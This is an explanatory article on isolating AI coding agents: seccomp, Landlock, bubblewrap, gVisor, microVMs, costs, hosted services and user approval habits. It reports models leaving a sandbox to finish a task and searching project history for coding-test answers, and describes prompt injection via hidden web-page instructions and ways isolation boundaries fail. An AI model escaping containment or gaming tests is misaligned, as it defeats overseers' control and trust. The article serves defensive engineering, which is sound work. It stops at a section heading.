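# Isolating AI agents: what to reuse, what to build, and how strong isolation should be for the oversight available

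## The parts of an agent sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or access to files. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can edit a program, install software or send a message, often over many steps and without a person checking each one. A sandbox is the set of controls that limits what the agent's code can read, change and contact while it works. Sandboxes are much older than language models. Browsers put one around web pages, and smartphones put one around each app. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* uses the example of an agent that sorts photographs. The sandbox for that agent might let commands read and change the pictures folder but block the network, so that they cannot upload anything.

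Most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox, according to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper that presents a sandbox for Apple computers, though the evidence is anecdotal. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, applies its sandbox automatically in its default mode, whereas the sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. Outsiders also struggle to judge existing sandboxes. Willison (2026) complains that makers of such products rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough to show how far one can trust them. In the same note, Willison praises an exception, Anthropic's article of the same title, *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), which describes the sandboxes around three products and several ways in which they failed.

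### From the model's output to the kernel

When a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a program's tests fail, the model cannot run the tests itself, because it only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program called the agent loop runs them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps. The loop assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". If it returns a tool call, the loop runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from the user can set off hundreds of these rounds.

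Once the loop has started the command, the command runs like any other program and needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, processes and network. To save a picture, for example, a photo editor sends the kernel one request to open a file and another to write the data, and the kernel carries out or refuses each one. These requests are called system calls. Linux has roughly 340 of them, by the count in shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that an untrusted program can reach and try to misuse.

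Some sandboxes put a second kernel between the agent's commands and the host's kernel. The host is the real machine, such as a Mac, and the guest is a virtual machine running on it, such as one running Windows. A command inside the guest sends its system calls to the guest's kernel and has no direct access to the host's.

On its way from the model to the network and back, a command passes five points where something can stop it or its consequences:

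1. The model may not produce the harmful command at all, because of its training.
2. The agent loop can check the command before starting it. A fixed rule may refuse it, a classifier (a second model that judges proposed actions) may block it, or the loop may pause and ask the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation treats such approvals as a separate control: the sandbox sets technical limits, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them.
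3. The kernel can refuse individual system calls while the command runs. The loop starts the command with restrictions attached, and every further program that the command starts inherits them. If the test suite tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the attempt fails.
4. A proxy can refuse the connection. Traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress, and an upload or an outgoing email would be everyday examples. In the design that Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox and compares each destination with an allowlist. An allowlist works like the guest list at a private party: it names who may pass, and the doorman turns everyone else away.
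5. A filter can inspect the command's output before the model receives it. By then the command has already run, so this protects the next action and not the current one.

The kernel and the proxy can only stop what passes through them, and much does not. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers its shell tool but not tools from MCP servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent more abilities. In Claude Code, MCP servers and the built-in tools for reading and editing files also run outside the sandbox. A setting that forbids sandboxed commands to read a folder therefore does not stop the built-in reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states the general condition that a sandbox is effective only if all the relevant effects go through it. Anthropic advises users who want everything behind one boundary to run all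 of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by source. One source is user misuse, where a person directs the agent to do something harmful. The person may intend damage, but may also just want to skip an annoying check, or may run a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour means the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In the company's view, better models do not clearly solve this problem. They make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

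External attackers target an agent through the files, tools and network connections it uses. Some of their methods are conventional attacks on the software around the model. In prompt injection, a newer method, they hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to forward the user's emails. The model receives the user's request and the page's text as a single stream, with no reliable marker to separate instructions from material it should only read.

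Each of these three requires something quite different from a defence that has to recognise harm. A classifier that looks for suspicious text in web pages helps little when the user types the instruction. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that read like routine work, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

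A limit on what the agent can reach works without having to detect harmful behaviour. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether because of a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, bases its whole approach on this principle. It treats the model as an untrusted component, makes no assumptions about its behaviour, and places enforcement outside the model.

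Training and classifiers have nevertheless become much better. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the last, their success rate rose to 5–6%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the later Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a general Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But if the 129 scenarios were independent trials, a true success rate of 1% would still produce zero successes more than a quarter of the time. An agent that reads thousands of pages also gives attackers many attempts, and they may need only one to succeed.

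So model-level defences make failures less frequent, while limits on reach reduce the damage a failure can do. The most damage an agent could do if everything inside its sandbox went wrong is usually called the blast radius. Similarly, a thief who steals a caretaker's master key can get into every flat in a building, even if the caretaker is as honest as a cleaner who has the key to only one.

This argument for hard limits needs three qualifications. First, a limit caps the damage without preventing it, since an agent can still ruin every file it has permission to change. Damage can also spread later if a command alters a file inside the permitted folder that another program then runs with the user's full rights, which OpenAI gives as a reason to combine the sandbox with training. Second, a limit only works against user misuse if the user cannot lift it. OpenAI (2026) describes requirements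 for its own staff's use of Codex that administrators set and users cannot override, but a developer working alone on a laptop is usually the administrator as well. Third, the limit has to be the right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that enforcing a policy perfectly does not show that the policy captures what people meant.

### Four kinds of part

A sandbox combines software of very different origins, and knowing a part's origin helps a lot in predicting how it will fail.

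An established mechanism is widely used software designed and tested as a security boundary against hostile code. Examples are hypervisors, which run virtual machines; seccomp, which filters system calls on Linux; and gVisor, which places a substitute kernel between a program and the host kernel.

Configuration means the settings that determine what an established mechanism permits, such as which folders the agent may write to. It is a separate category because a sound mechanism with the wrong settings protects very little. GitLab runs agents on its software-development platform inside a sandbox that Anthropic published, and it warns customers that the rules are simple to state and easy to get wrong. If the sandbox cannot start, GitLab runs the agent's job without protection and logs a warning, unless an administrator has set such jobs to fail.

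A custom component is one that the deploying team wrote itself, such as a network proxy or a permission checker. A supporting service is ordinary software that the agent may contact but that nobody designed as a security boundary, such as a server that supplies software packages.

The table sorts the parts of a simple sandbox for a coding agent on Linux, from the point of view of the team that built Claude Code. The sandbox follows Claude Code's design, with two common services added.

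| Part | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| bubblewrap | Starts each command with a restricted view of the file system | Established mechanism |
| seccomp | Refuses chosen system calls, here to block local connections to other programs | Established mechanism |
| List of writable folders | Determines where commands may change files | Configuration |
| List of permitted domains | Determines which destinations count as approved | Configuration |
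| Network proxy | Compares each outgoing connection with the list of domains | Custom component |
| Permission checker in the agent loop | Allows a command, refuses it or refers it to the user | Custom component |
| Package server | Supplies the libraries that the project needs | Supporting service |
| Code-hosting site | Stores the project and receives changes | Supporting service |

Only two of the eight rows are established mechanisms. Anthropic points out that file limits and network limits are each much less effective without the other, because an agent with open network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file can use that ability to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

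Some parts are hard to classify as custom or established. The proxy in the sandbox software GitLab adopted from Anthropic is not strictly a custom component, because GitLab did not write it, but it is not yet an established mechanism either, because it has been exposed to attack for far less time than a hypervisor. Outsiders can inspect the published code, which helps, but it still seems safer to review a new borrowed part about as closely as one's own code.

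An off-the-shelf part may not have been designed as a security boundary. The developers of a hypervisor assume that the guest may be hostile and test accordingly, while the developers of a package server mostly have to serve clients that want packages. A package server can therefore be mature, popular and well maintained but still unsuitable for containing an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under test had reached the internet through a flaw in third-party package software, the one network path their sandbox left open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires any enforcing part that the agent can reach to withstand deliberate misuse, just as a kernel must safely handle whatever system calls a hostile program sends it. By that standard, the package software became part of the boundary as soon as containment depended on it, whatever its makers had intended. A custom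 proxy is designed as a boundary, but few people have tried to break it.

### The decisions ahead

How strong a sandbox's isolation must be depends on how much damage the agent could do and on oversight, meaning the ability of a person or monitor to understand what the agent is doing and stop it in time.

The team must then choose what to reuse. Anthropic reports that the established mechanisms held in its products while its own additions failed, which favours reuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead recommends small, purpose-built enforcement parts because they leave less to attack. That advice is compatible with reuse for a hypervisor, but harder to reconcile with it for something like a proxy.

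The remaining decision is where to focus review effort, which is always scarce. Before launching code execution in its chat product, Anthropic relied on the long track records of gVisor and seccomp and had its reviewers examine the newer components around them. A team with a large package server inside its boundary would have to review that server too.

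## How seccomp, gVisor and virtual machines isolate code

A hostile program can only exploit mistakes in code it can reach, so the most useful fact about an isolation mechanism is how much attack surface it leaves. The attack surface for an unconfined program on Linux is the entire host kernel. Namespaces, seccomp and Landlock leave the program on the host kernel but restrict what it can see or request. gVisor puts a smaller substitute kernel between the program and the host kernel. A virtual machine gives the program its own complete kernel and exposes the host only through a hypervisor and some emulated devices.

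### Controls that share the host kernel

A container is an ordinary group of processes on the host that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Linux creates this view with eight types of namespace, each for one kind of resource, such as process numbers, mounted file systems, network interfaces or user identities. A process in its own mount namespace can have a different root folder from the rest of the machine, and a process in its own user namespace can be the administrator there while remaining an unprivileged user on the host. A related feature, control groups, caps how much processor time and memory a container uses. This stops a runaway test suite from exhausting the machine, but doesn't reduce the kernel code it can reach.

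shayon.dev describes namespaces as visibility walls and not as security boundaries. A containerised program cannot see its neighbour's files, but it sends its system calls to the same kernel as its neighbour, and a bug in the kernel's handling of any of those calls undoes the separation. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, adds that namespaces lack the fine-grained rules that access control needs, and that their complexity can itself cause security problems. For example, any user can normally create a user namespace, and doing so grants every administrator privilege within it. That opens up kernel code that ordinary programs could not otherwise reach, so a feature that narrows the view can widen the attack surface.

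The program that sets up the namespaces is also part of the isolation boundary, even though it finishes most of its work before the untrusted code starts. In January 2024, a flaw in runc, the standard program for starting containers, gave containers access to the host's files. The mount namespace was intact, but runc had not cleaned up properly before handing control to the container. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025, all in the way it mounted files.

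#### Seccomp

Namespaces restrict what a program sees, while seccomp restricts which system calls it can make. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, it works as follows:

1. A launcher, such as the agent loop, sets a flag on itself that stops it and its descendants from gaining privileges by running a more powerful program. Without this flag, the kernel accepts filters only from administrators.
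2. The launcher hands the kernel a filter, a tiny program in a restricted language that engineers first developed for sorting network packets.
3. The launcher starts the agent's command, which inherits the filter.
4. At each system call, the kernel runs the filter before it carries out the call. The filter receives the number that identifies the call, the type of processor interface in use and the call's arguments.
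5. The filter returns a verdict. The kernel then carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process, logs the call or passes it to a supervising program. If several filters apply, the strictest verdict wins.

The arguments in step 4 are plain numbers, which causes seccomp's best-known limitation. When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel a pointer, which is the address in memory where the file's name begins. The filter can check the address but cannot read the name stored there. So it can block all file opening, or opening for writing, but it cannot allow a program to open a holiday photo and block it from opening a private key.

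The kernel's developers deliberately prevented seccomp filters from reading file names. If a filter could read a name, the program might change it after the check and before the kernel used it, and the kernel would then open a file that nobody had approved. Filters can safely check plain numbers because the kernel has already copied them. The same problem can arise when a filter passes a call to a supervising program. The supervisor can read the name from memory, but it must copy the name before deciding, and a careless design could still let the program change the name after the check.

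Docker, a container program, blocks about 40 to 50 system calls by default and allows about 300. Each permitted call still runs the host kernel's code. The Linux kernel documentation recommends system call filtering as a tool for building sandboxes, but says that filtering itself "isn't a sandbox". It also warns that call numbers can differ between processor interfaces, so a filter that checks only the number may block the wrong calls.

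#### Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, can distinguish the photo from the key, which seccomp cannot do. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions allowed in each, for example reading and running programs under the system folder and changing files only under the project folder. The kernel refuses every other action of the kinds the list covers. It applies the rules after it has found the actual file, so the program can't get around them by changing the file's name in memory.

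A process can restrict itself with Landlock without an administrator's help, which makes Landlock convenient on a developer's laptop. The process can later add restrictions but never remove them, and its children inherit them. A process can stack up to 16 sets of rules, and an action must satisfy all of them.

Landlock at first controlled only access to files. Version 4 added rules for TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, and version 10 added rules for UDP. Version 12 can also limit the use of administrator privileges and new namespaces, which addresses the user-namespace problem above. The network rules specify port numbers, not destinations, so they can allow web traffic but cannot limit it to particular websites. Sandboxes that need an allowlist of domains therefore add a proxy.

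The version numbers also matter for safety. Salaün recommends that programs use whichever restrictions the running kernel supports and drop the rest. On a kernel without Landlock, the sample code reports the problem and returns without restricting anything. That is reasonable for a photo viewer that uses Landlock as an extra precaution, but an agent sandbox that relies on a missing restriction should probably refuse to start. Container images can also cause problems because they often combine several folders into one merged view, and a Landlock rule on one of the underlying folders does not restrict the merged view.

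#### Bubblewrap and Seatbelt

Few teams call these kernel features directly. On Linux, many use a small launcher called bubblewrap. According to Arch Linux's manual page, *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap starts with an empty file system in memory, which disappears when the last process exits. The caller then adds folders one by one, and can also request separate namespaces for processes, users and the network. The command cannot see any folder the caller has not added. According to its README, bubblewrap also sets the flag that stops processes from gaining privileges, which closes a traditional way out of such restricted file systems.

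But the bubblewrap developers call it a toolkit, not a ready-made sandbox, and say that the arguments passed to it entirely determine the level of protection. So when an application in Flatpak, a packaging system that uses bubblewrap, was able to send input to the terminal that had launched it, they classed the flaw as Flatpak's rather than bubblewrap's.

Seatbelt is the corresponding mechanism on macOS, where a command called sandbox-exec starts a program under a written policy. The macOS kernel checks the program's actions against that policy, so Seatbelt is more like Landlock than a container. A typical policy for a coding agent lets it read most files, write only to the project and a temporary folder, and use the network only after approval. *SideKernel* treats Seatbelt as a shared-kernel mechanism but does not rank it below a microVM in general, because the ranking depends on the threat.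 A good policy may be enough to stop a careless agent from deleting the wrong folder, but it contains code that attacks the kernel only if the kernel withstands the attack.

#### Why a sound kernel matters

The kernel enforces all these controls, and it also handles requests from the untrusted program. If a permitted request triggers a bug that lets the program corrupt kernel memory, the file rules and filters no longer restrict it. Red Hat points out that a network proxy or supervisor on the same machine shares that kernel, so an attack could corrupt the proxy or supervisor as well as bypass it. This risk is more pressing for coding agents because they routinely install packages and compile unfamiliar code, any of which may be hostile.

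These controls add little delay for an agent that waits several seconds for each model response. *Sandlock* (2026) tested a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp on Redis, a database that handles very large numbers of small requests. The slowest 1% of requests took at least 0.51 milliseconds (ms) with the tool and 0.49 ms without it. Under Docker, throughput was about 76% of the unconfined level, and the slowest requests took about three times as long. *Nexus* (2026) ran the same program inside and outside a Docker container and found that the container added between 0.026 and 1.187 ms per request. *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026) took 0.82 seconds to create, start and remove a container for each of 1,260 agent tasks, and no container failed.

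### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed and published as open source, runs its substitute kernel as an ordinary process, or in user space, as programmers say. It has two main parts: the Sentry, which does the work of a kernel, and the Gofer, which handles files. Suppose a test script inside gVisor opens a file called results.csv. In the design that shayon.dev and *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describe, the request travels like this:

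1. The script makes a normal system call. Nobody has to modify or recompile it.
2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host kernel carries it out. Since 2023, its default method has used seccomp, here not to refuse calls but to redirect them to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry reads the file's name and looks it up in its own records of folders, permissions and open files. It can use the name safely, which a seccomp filter cannot, because it makes its own copy and then carries out the call itself.
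4. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry completes the request alone.
5. If the file is on the host, the Sentry sends a request to the Gofer over a narrow protocol for file operations. The Gofer opens the real file with an ordinary system call to the host kernel.
6. The Sentry records the file as open and returns a number to the script, which uses that number for later reads and writes.

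The script therefore reaches the Sentry, which reimplements about 200 Linux system calls. It reaches the host only indirectly, through the Gofer and the roughly 70 host system calls that the Sentry is allowed to make. To break out, an attacker would need one bug to take over the Sentry and then another that can be exploited within those limits. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the language of the Linux kernel, but it has still had vulnerabilities. Adopting gVisor means relying on a smaller body of code being easier to keep secure than the whole of Linux, which seems likely but is not certain.

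*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* notes that gVisor intercepts system calls but does not necessarily make private copies of the host's files. Two sandboxes started from the same image may use the same cached files in the host's memory, and small differences in timing can then reveal to one something about what the other is doing. If a service's customers must learn nothing about one another, its operators have to consider shared storage separately from system calls.

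Performance depends on how often a program makes system calls. A long calculation makes few and runs at nearly full speed. Unpacking a software package with thousands of small files makes them constantly, and each call takes longer because it goes through the Sentry. The Sentry also does not implement every Linux system call. Most programs never use the missing ones, but a program that depends on one gets an error. Programs also cannot load extensions into the host's Linux kernel, because they have no access to it.

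The best-known studies of gVisor's overhead date from 2019 and 2020, before gVisor changed its interception method in 2023, so their figures are now mostly of historical interest. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a 90-day deployment of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added about 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. The connection delay was negligible because the model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond. The slower reads did not matter much either, because the agents were not waiting for files while the model worked. The overhead might matter more for an agent that spends most of its time compiling a large program.

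### Virtual machines and microVMs

Virtual machines rely on a separate mode that Intel and AMD processors provide for guests. In this mode, the guest's code, including its kernel, runs directly on the processor. The guest kernel manages memory as usual, but the processor translates every address through an additional table that only the hypervisor can change, so the guest has no address for the host's memory. When the guest does something it can't complete on its own, the processor pauses it and transfers control to the hypervisor.

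On Linux, the hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host kernel. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the devices a computer would normally contain. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes the classic pairing, in which KVM runs the guest and QEMU emulates its devices. An emulated disk, for instance, is software that looks like a disk to the guest and stores its contents in a file on the host.

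When the test script from the gVisor example opens results.csv in a virtual machine, the guest's kernel handles the whole system call. If it needs data from the disk, it requests numbered blocks from the emulated disk, and the monitor reads them from the disk's file on the host. The host kernel never receives the script's system call or the name results.csv. To escape, code that takes over the guest's kernel must still find a flaw in the hypervisor, the device emulation or the processor. According to shayon.dev, the software part of that attack surface is orders of magnitude smaller than a shared kernel's.

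Convenience features such as shared folders can enlarge a virtual machine's attack surface again. Many teams want the agent to work directly on a folder on the host. The folder-sharing software then passes file requests out of the guest, not just disk blocks, and the program that receives them becomes part of the isolation boundary. Virtual machines on the same hardware can also leak information through timing if they run on processor cores that share internal state, or if the host merges their identical memory pages. Cloud providers avoid doing either across different customers.

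#### Full virtual machines, Firecracker and Kata Containers

A full virtual machine imitates a complete computer, so it can run almost any operating system, including Windows, but each imitated component is host code that a hostile guest can attack. A microVM omits most of these components. AWS built Firecracker, the best-known microVM monitor, to run thousands of small, short-lived functions on a single server, and its developers presented it at the NSDI conference in 2020. Its omissions include support for graphics processors and for adding processors while the guest is running. Other monitors, such as Cloud Hypervisor, keep these features and still start quickly, so an agent that trains models on a graphics processor would need one of those.

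Kata Containers is software that runs each container, or each small group of containers, inside a lightweight virtual machine. A team can keep its container images and usual management tools, and often only has to change a setting that selects how its containers run. Apple's Containerization framework similarly gives each container on a Mac its own small virtual machine, whereas Docker on a Mac traditionally runs all containers in a single one.

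Since the guest runs a real Linux kernel, compatibility is generally better than with gVisor. The difficulties are mostly in configuration. Fedora Magazine describes how to run coding agents in local microVMs with Podman, a container tool, and a monitor library called libkrun. The default memory was so small that the system might kill the agent's programs. The microVM ignored the user account specified in the container image and started as administrator. Files in shared folders needed extra settings to have the right owner. The article also cautions that a microVM does not isolate code perfectly, and recommends a full virtual machine, or one in the cloud, for software that might be dangerous. MicroVMs emulate fewer devices than full virtual machines, which by itself would suggest stronger isolation, but monitors also differ in how carefully they separate guest from host. Knowing which monitor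 is used is therefore more informative than knowing that it runs a microVM.

### Measured costs in 2026

These overheads are difficult to compare across studies. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) recommends identical hardware, equal shares of processor and memory, and a clear distinction between cold and warm starts, but few comparisons meet all three conditions. Segarra, Penna and colleagues (2026) come close in *Nanvix*. They ran the same small web server under each mechanism on one machine. With nothing running beforehand, they measured the time from sending a first request to receiving the response. They then measured the round trip for further requests to the running server.

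| Mechanism | First response, median | First response, slowest 1% took at least | Later round trip, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 19 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, fresh start | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor, fresh start | 1,048 ms | 1,070 ms | 0.20 ms |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | not measured |
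| Cloud Hypervisor, from a snapshot | 41 ms | 118 ms | not measured |

The comparison is meant to promote a new system, Nanvix, and a team trying to show Firecracker at its best might have tuned it more. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds. Segarra and colleagues' figure also includes setting up the network, starting the application and receiving its response, so the two figures do not really conflict.

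gVisor's typical start is more than six times faster than a fresh microVM, but its slowest starts are slower than Firecracker's. Once everything is running, gVisor is the slowest of the group. The order also changed under load. Segarra and colleagues replayed a minute of real traffic from Huawei's cloud and started a new sandbox for every request, a deliberately harsh test. Ordinary processes kept up with 4,310 requests per second and Firecracker with 43, but gVisor with fewer than 9. The authors attribute the limit to competition for the host's resources, not to a lack of memory. A team that plans to start hundreds of sandboxes at the same moment should therefore test precisely that, because the time for a single start predicts it badly.

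Stronger isolation is not always slower. *ParaCell* (2026) found that ordinary containers performed worse than a form of virtualised container on a storage test with many small operations. The paper suggests that the cause is the kernel's protections against processor flaws, which slow down each system call to a shared kernel.

#### Snapshots

The table also shows why so many services use snapshots. A snapshot is a saved copy of a running sandbox, including its memory, which the host can load instead of starting from scratch. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that microVMs in particular need snapshots because each new virtual machine needs its own virtual processors, network interface and disk, whereas a new process can be copied from an existing one with little overhead.

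Downloading and loading packages may cause more delay than starting the sandbox itself. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied data-analysis scripts in gVisor sandboxes. When the machine had to download a container image first, a sandbox took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack one layer of packages. With the packages already on disk, Python still took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds to load a single large one. Loading a snapshot that already had the package in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

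Sivaraman and colleagues estimated from 50 snapshots of different sizes that loading one takes 0.32 seconds plus 3.1 ms per megabyte. A 32-megabyte snapshot, enough for four common data-analysis packages, should load in about 0.42 seconds. A 500-megabyte snapshot would need almost 1.9 seconds, so it isn't worth putting every package into one snapshot. Their system keeps 33 snapshots and picks the best match for each script, which brought the average preparation time down to 0.77 seconds, compared with about 4.9 seconds on the same scripts for a single large image with all the packages on disk.

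Snapshots create security risks. Segarra and colleagues warn that a snapshot is safe to share between customers only if it contains no customer code and nothing that customer code may have influenced. Each copy must also reseed its random number generator after loading, or two sandboxes could generate the same secret key.

#### How much memory 500 sessions need

Memory costs money for as long as a session lasts, whereas start-up happens only once. Suppose a service wants to run 500 agent sessions at a time, each in its own microVM with 512 MiB of memory, and that the monitor needs another 5 MiB per session. The total is

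500 × (512 + 5) MiB = 258,500 MiB, or about 252 GiB.

The guests account for 250 GiB of this and the monitors for less than 2.5 GiB, about 1%. Halving the monitors' memory would save little more than 1 GiB, while halving the guests' would save 125 GiB. Comparing the overhead of different monitors is therefore mostly wasted effort, and it matters more to get the 512 figure right.

It is hard to choose how much memory to give a session. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that memory, not processor time, limited how many could share a machine. The agent software needed a steady 185 MB or so, but compilers and test runs caused short bursts of up to 15.4 times the average. If a session averaged only 185 MB, such a burst would need about 2.8 GB, more than five times what the example provides. Memory needs also varied by a factor of 20 between tasks and by a factor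 of 1.8 between runs of the same task.

A team can give every guest enough memory for its peak use, but most of that memory will sit unused most of the time. It can give the guests less and accept that some builds will crash. Or it can allocate more memory in total than the machine has, assuming that the guests will not all need it at once. Snapshots also help, because the host can load only the parts that the guest uses. In the Huawei test, Firecracker's memory use peaked at 2,211 MiB with fresh starts and 382 MiB with snapshots, at the same request rate. However, that test ran a tiny web server, and a compiler would leave much less of its memory unused.

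### Hosted services

A team can also rent the isolation. InfoQ (2026) compared the large cloud providers in June and found that they use different mechanisms to isolate code that agents write. AWS Lambda MicroVMs use Firecracker and start from snapshots. Microsoft's Azure Container Apps uses microVMs on Hyper-V, Microsoft's own hypervisor. Google's GKE Agent Sandbox uses gVisor. Cloudflare uses containers, along with a lighter method for small scripts that isolates code inside a JavaScript engine. The choice of provider therefore only partly determines the mechanism. For example, AWS Labs publishes instructions for running agents under gVisor on AWS's service for Kubernetes, the common system for managing containers across many machines.

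The newest of these services is AWS's Nitro Sandboxes, which AWS says gives each container or group of containers the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) reports that the service launched on 9 November, that one line of configuration turns it on, and that AWS charges only for the underlying machines. Its isolated mode protects the machine from the agent. Its confidential mode also protects the agent's data from whoever administers the machine, by releasing decryption keys only after the hypervisor has proved which code is running. Neither mode restricts where the agent can connect, so customers must set those rules separately.

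If a separate kernel now takes one line to set up and carries no surcharge, a shared kernel is hard to justify on those machines for code that nobody has reviewed. The tradeoff is different on a laptop, where the user also has to deal with shared folders, memory and the quirks that Fedora Magazine describes.

### Comparing and combining the mechanisms

The start-up times for gVisor and microVMs in this table are the medians from Segarra and colleagues. The container figure comes from *VLM-in-Sandbox* and includes the time to remove the container, so it is not directly comparable.

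| Mechanism | Code that the program still reaches | Start-up | What becomes slow or breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock or Seatbelt | The host kernel | Close to an ordinary process | Programs that need files outside the permitted folders |
| Container with seccomp | The host kernel, except for the blocked system calls | 0.82 s, including removal | Programs that need a blocked call; some programs with heavy network traffic |
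| gVisor | The Sentry, and through it the Gofer and about 70 host system calls | 0.16 s | Many small file operations; programs that need a missing system call |
| MicroVM | Its own kernel, then the hypervisor and a few devices | About 1 s, or 0.04–0.07 s from a snapshot | Graphics processors under Firecracker; shared folders need care |
| Full virtual machine | Its own kernel, then the hypervisor and many devices | Usually several seconds | Little breaks, but memory use is high |

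Mechanisms from different rows work well together because they restrict different things. A microVM protects the host's kernel but doesn't stop an agent from deleting the project or sending it to a stranger. Landlock and a network proxy can restrict both actions, but they depend on the kernel being secure.

Red Hat tested such a combination in July 2026. Its engineers set up the same coding agent in Kata Containers, in NVIDIA's OpenShell, which combines Landlock and seccomp with a network proxy, and in OpenShell inside Kata. They then tried to send secrets out of each sandbox and to use a known flaw in the Linux kernel to affect other containers on the machine. They ran the first attack directly rather than through the model, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model would have refused. Kata alone let the secrets out. OpenShell alone kept the secrets in but did not stop the kernel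 attack. The combination stopped both attacks. Red Hat sells a product based on Kata, and a single attack of each type is a small sample, but the results are what one would expect from the design of each part.

Extra layers of isolation can go on either side of the main boundary. Inside a virtual machine, seccomp and Landlock can restrict individual commands, so that a test run cannot read another task's files. Outside it, the host can use seccomp and namespaces to restrict the virtual machine monitor, which is an ordinary host process. Code that escapes the guest through a faulty emulated disk then runs in a process that can do very little. Similarly, jobs that share a gVisor sandbox can each have their own namespaces and seccomp filter, and a job that escapes from them reaches the Sentry rather than the host kernel.

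Layers that all rely on the same kernel add less protection than independent layers, because one serious kernel bug can defeat Landlock, seccomp and namespaces together. A seccomp filter may still help if it blocks the system call that contains the bug.

An extra layer can make a sandbox weaker. In an example from shayon.dev, developers want to build a sandbox inside a Docker container, which requires an administrator privilege that containers normally lack. The quickest solution is to run the container in Docker's privileged mode, but this also switches off the seccomp filter, the limits on all other privileges and the isolation of devices. The developers gain a separate list of processes but lose most of what protected the host. It is safer to grant only the missing privilege, or to choose a mechanism that does not need it.

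## How closely people supervise agents in practice

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This safeguard depends on the user reading each request, understanding it and refusing the harmful ones. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, the loss of attention caused by too many approval requests.

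A team can check that assumption for its own deployment. The settings show whether the agent asks anyone for approval, and the logs show how people answer. To learn whether people would notice a harmful request, which neither of these shows, the team has to plant harmless imitations and count how many get approved.

### How often the agent asks at all

Many Claude Code users have turned off most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly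 as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

Experienced users are more likely to let agents act without asking for approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking each step.

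That seems plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety oversight. In about a third, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Users who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, so some of the rise in interruptions follows from the change in approvals. Intervening also only works if the user is watching. The median work step lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

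### What an approval rate measures

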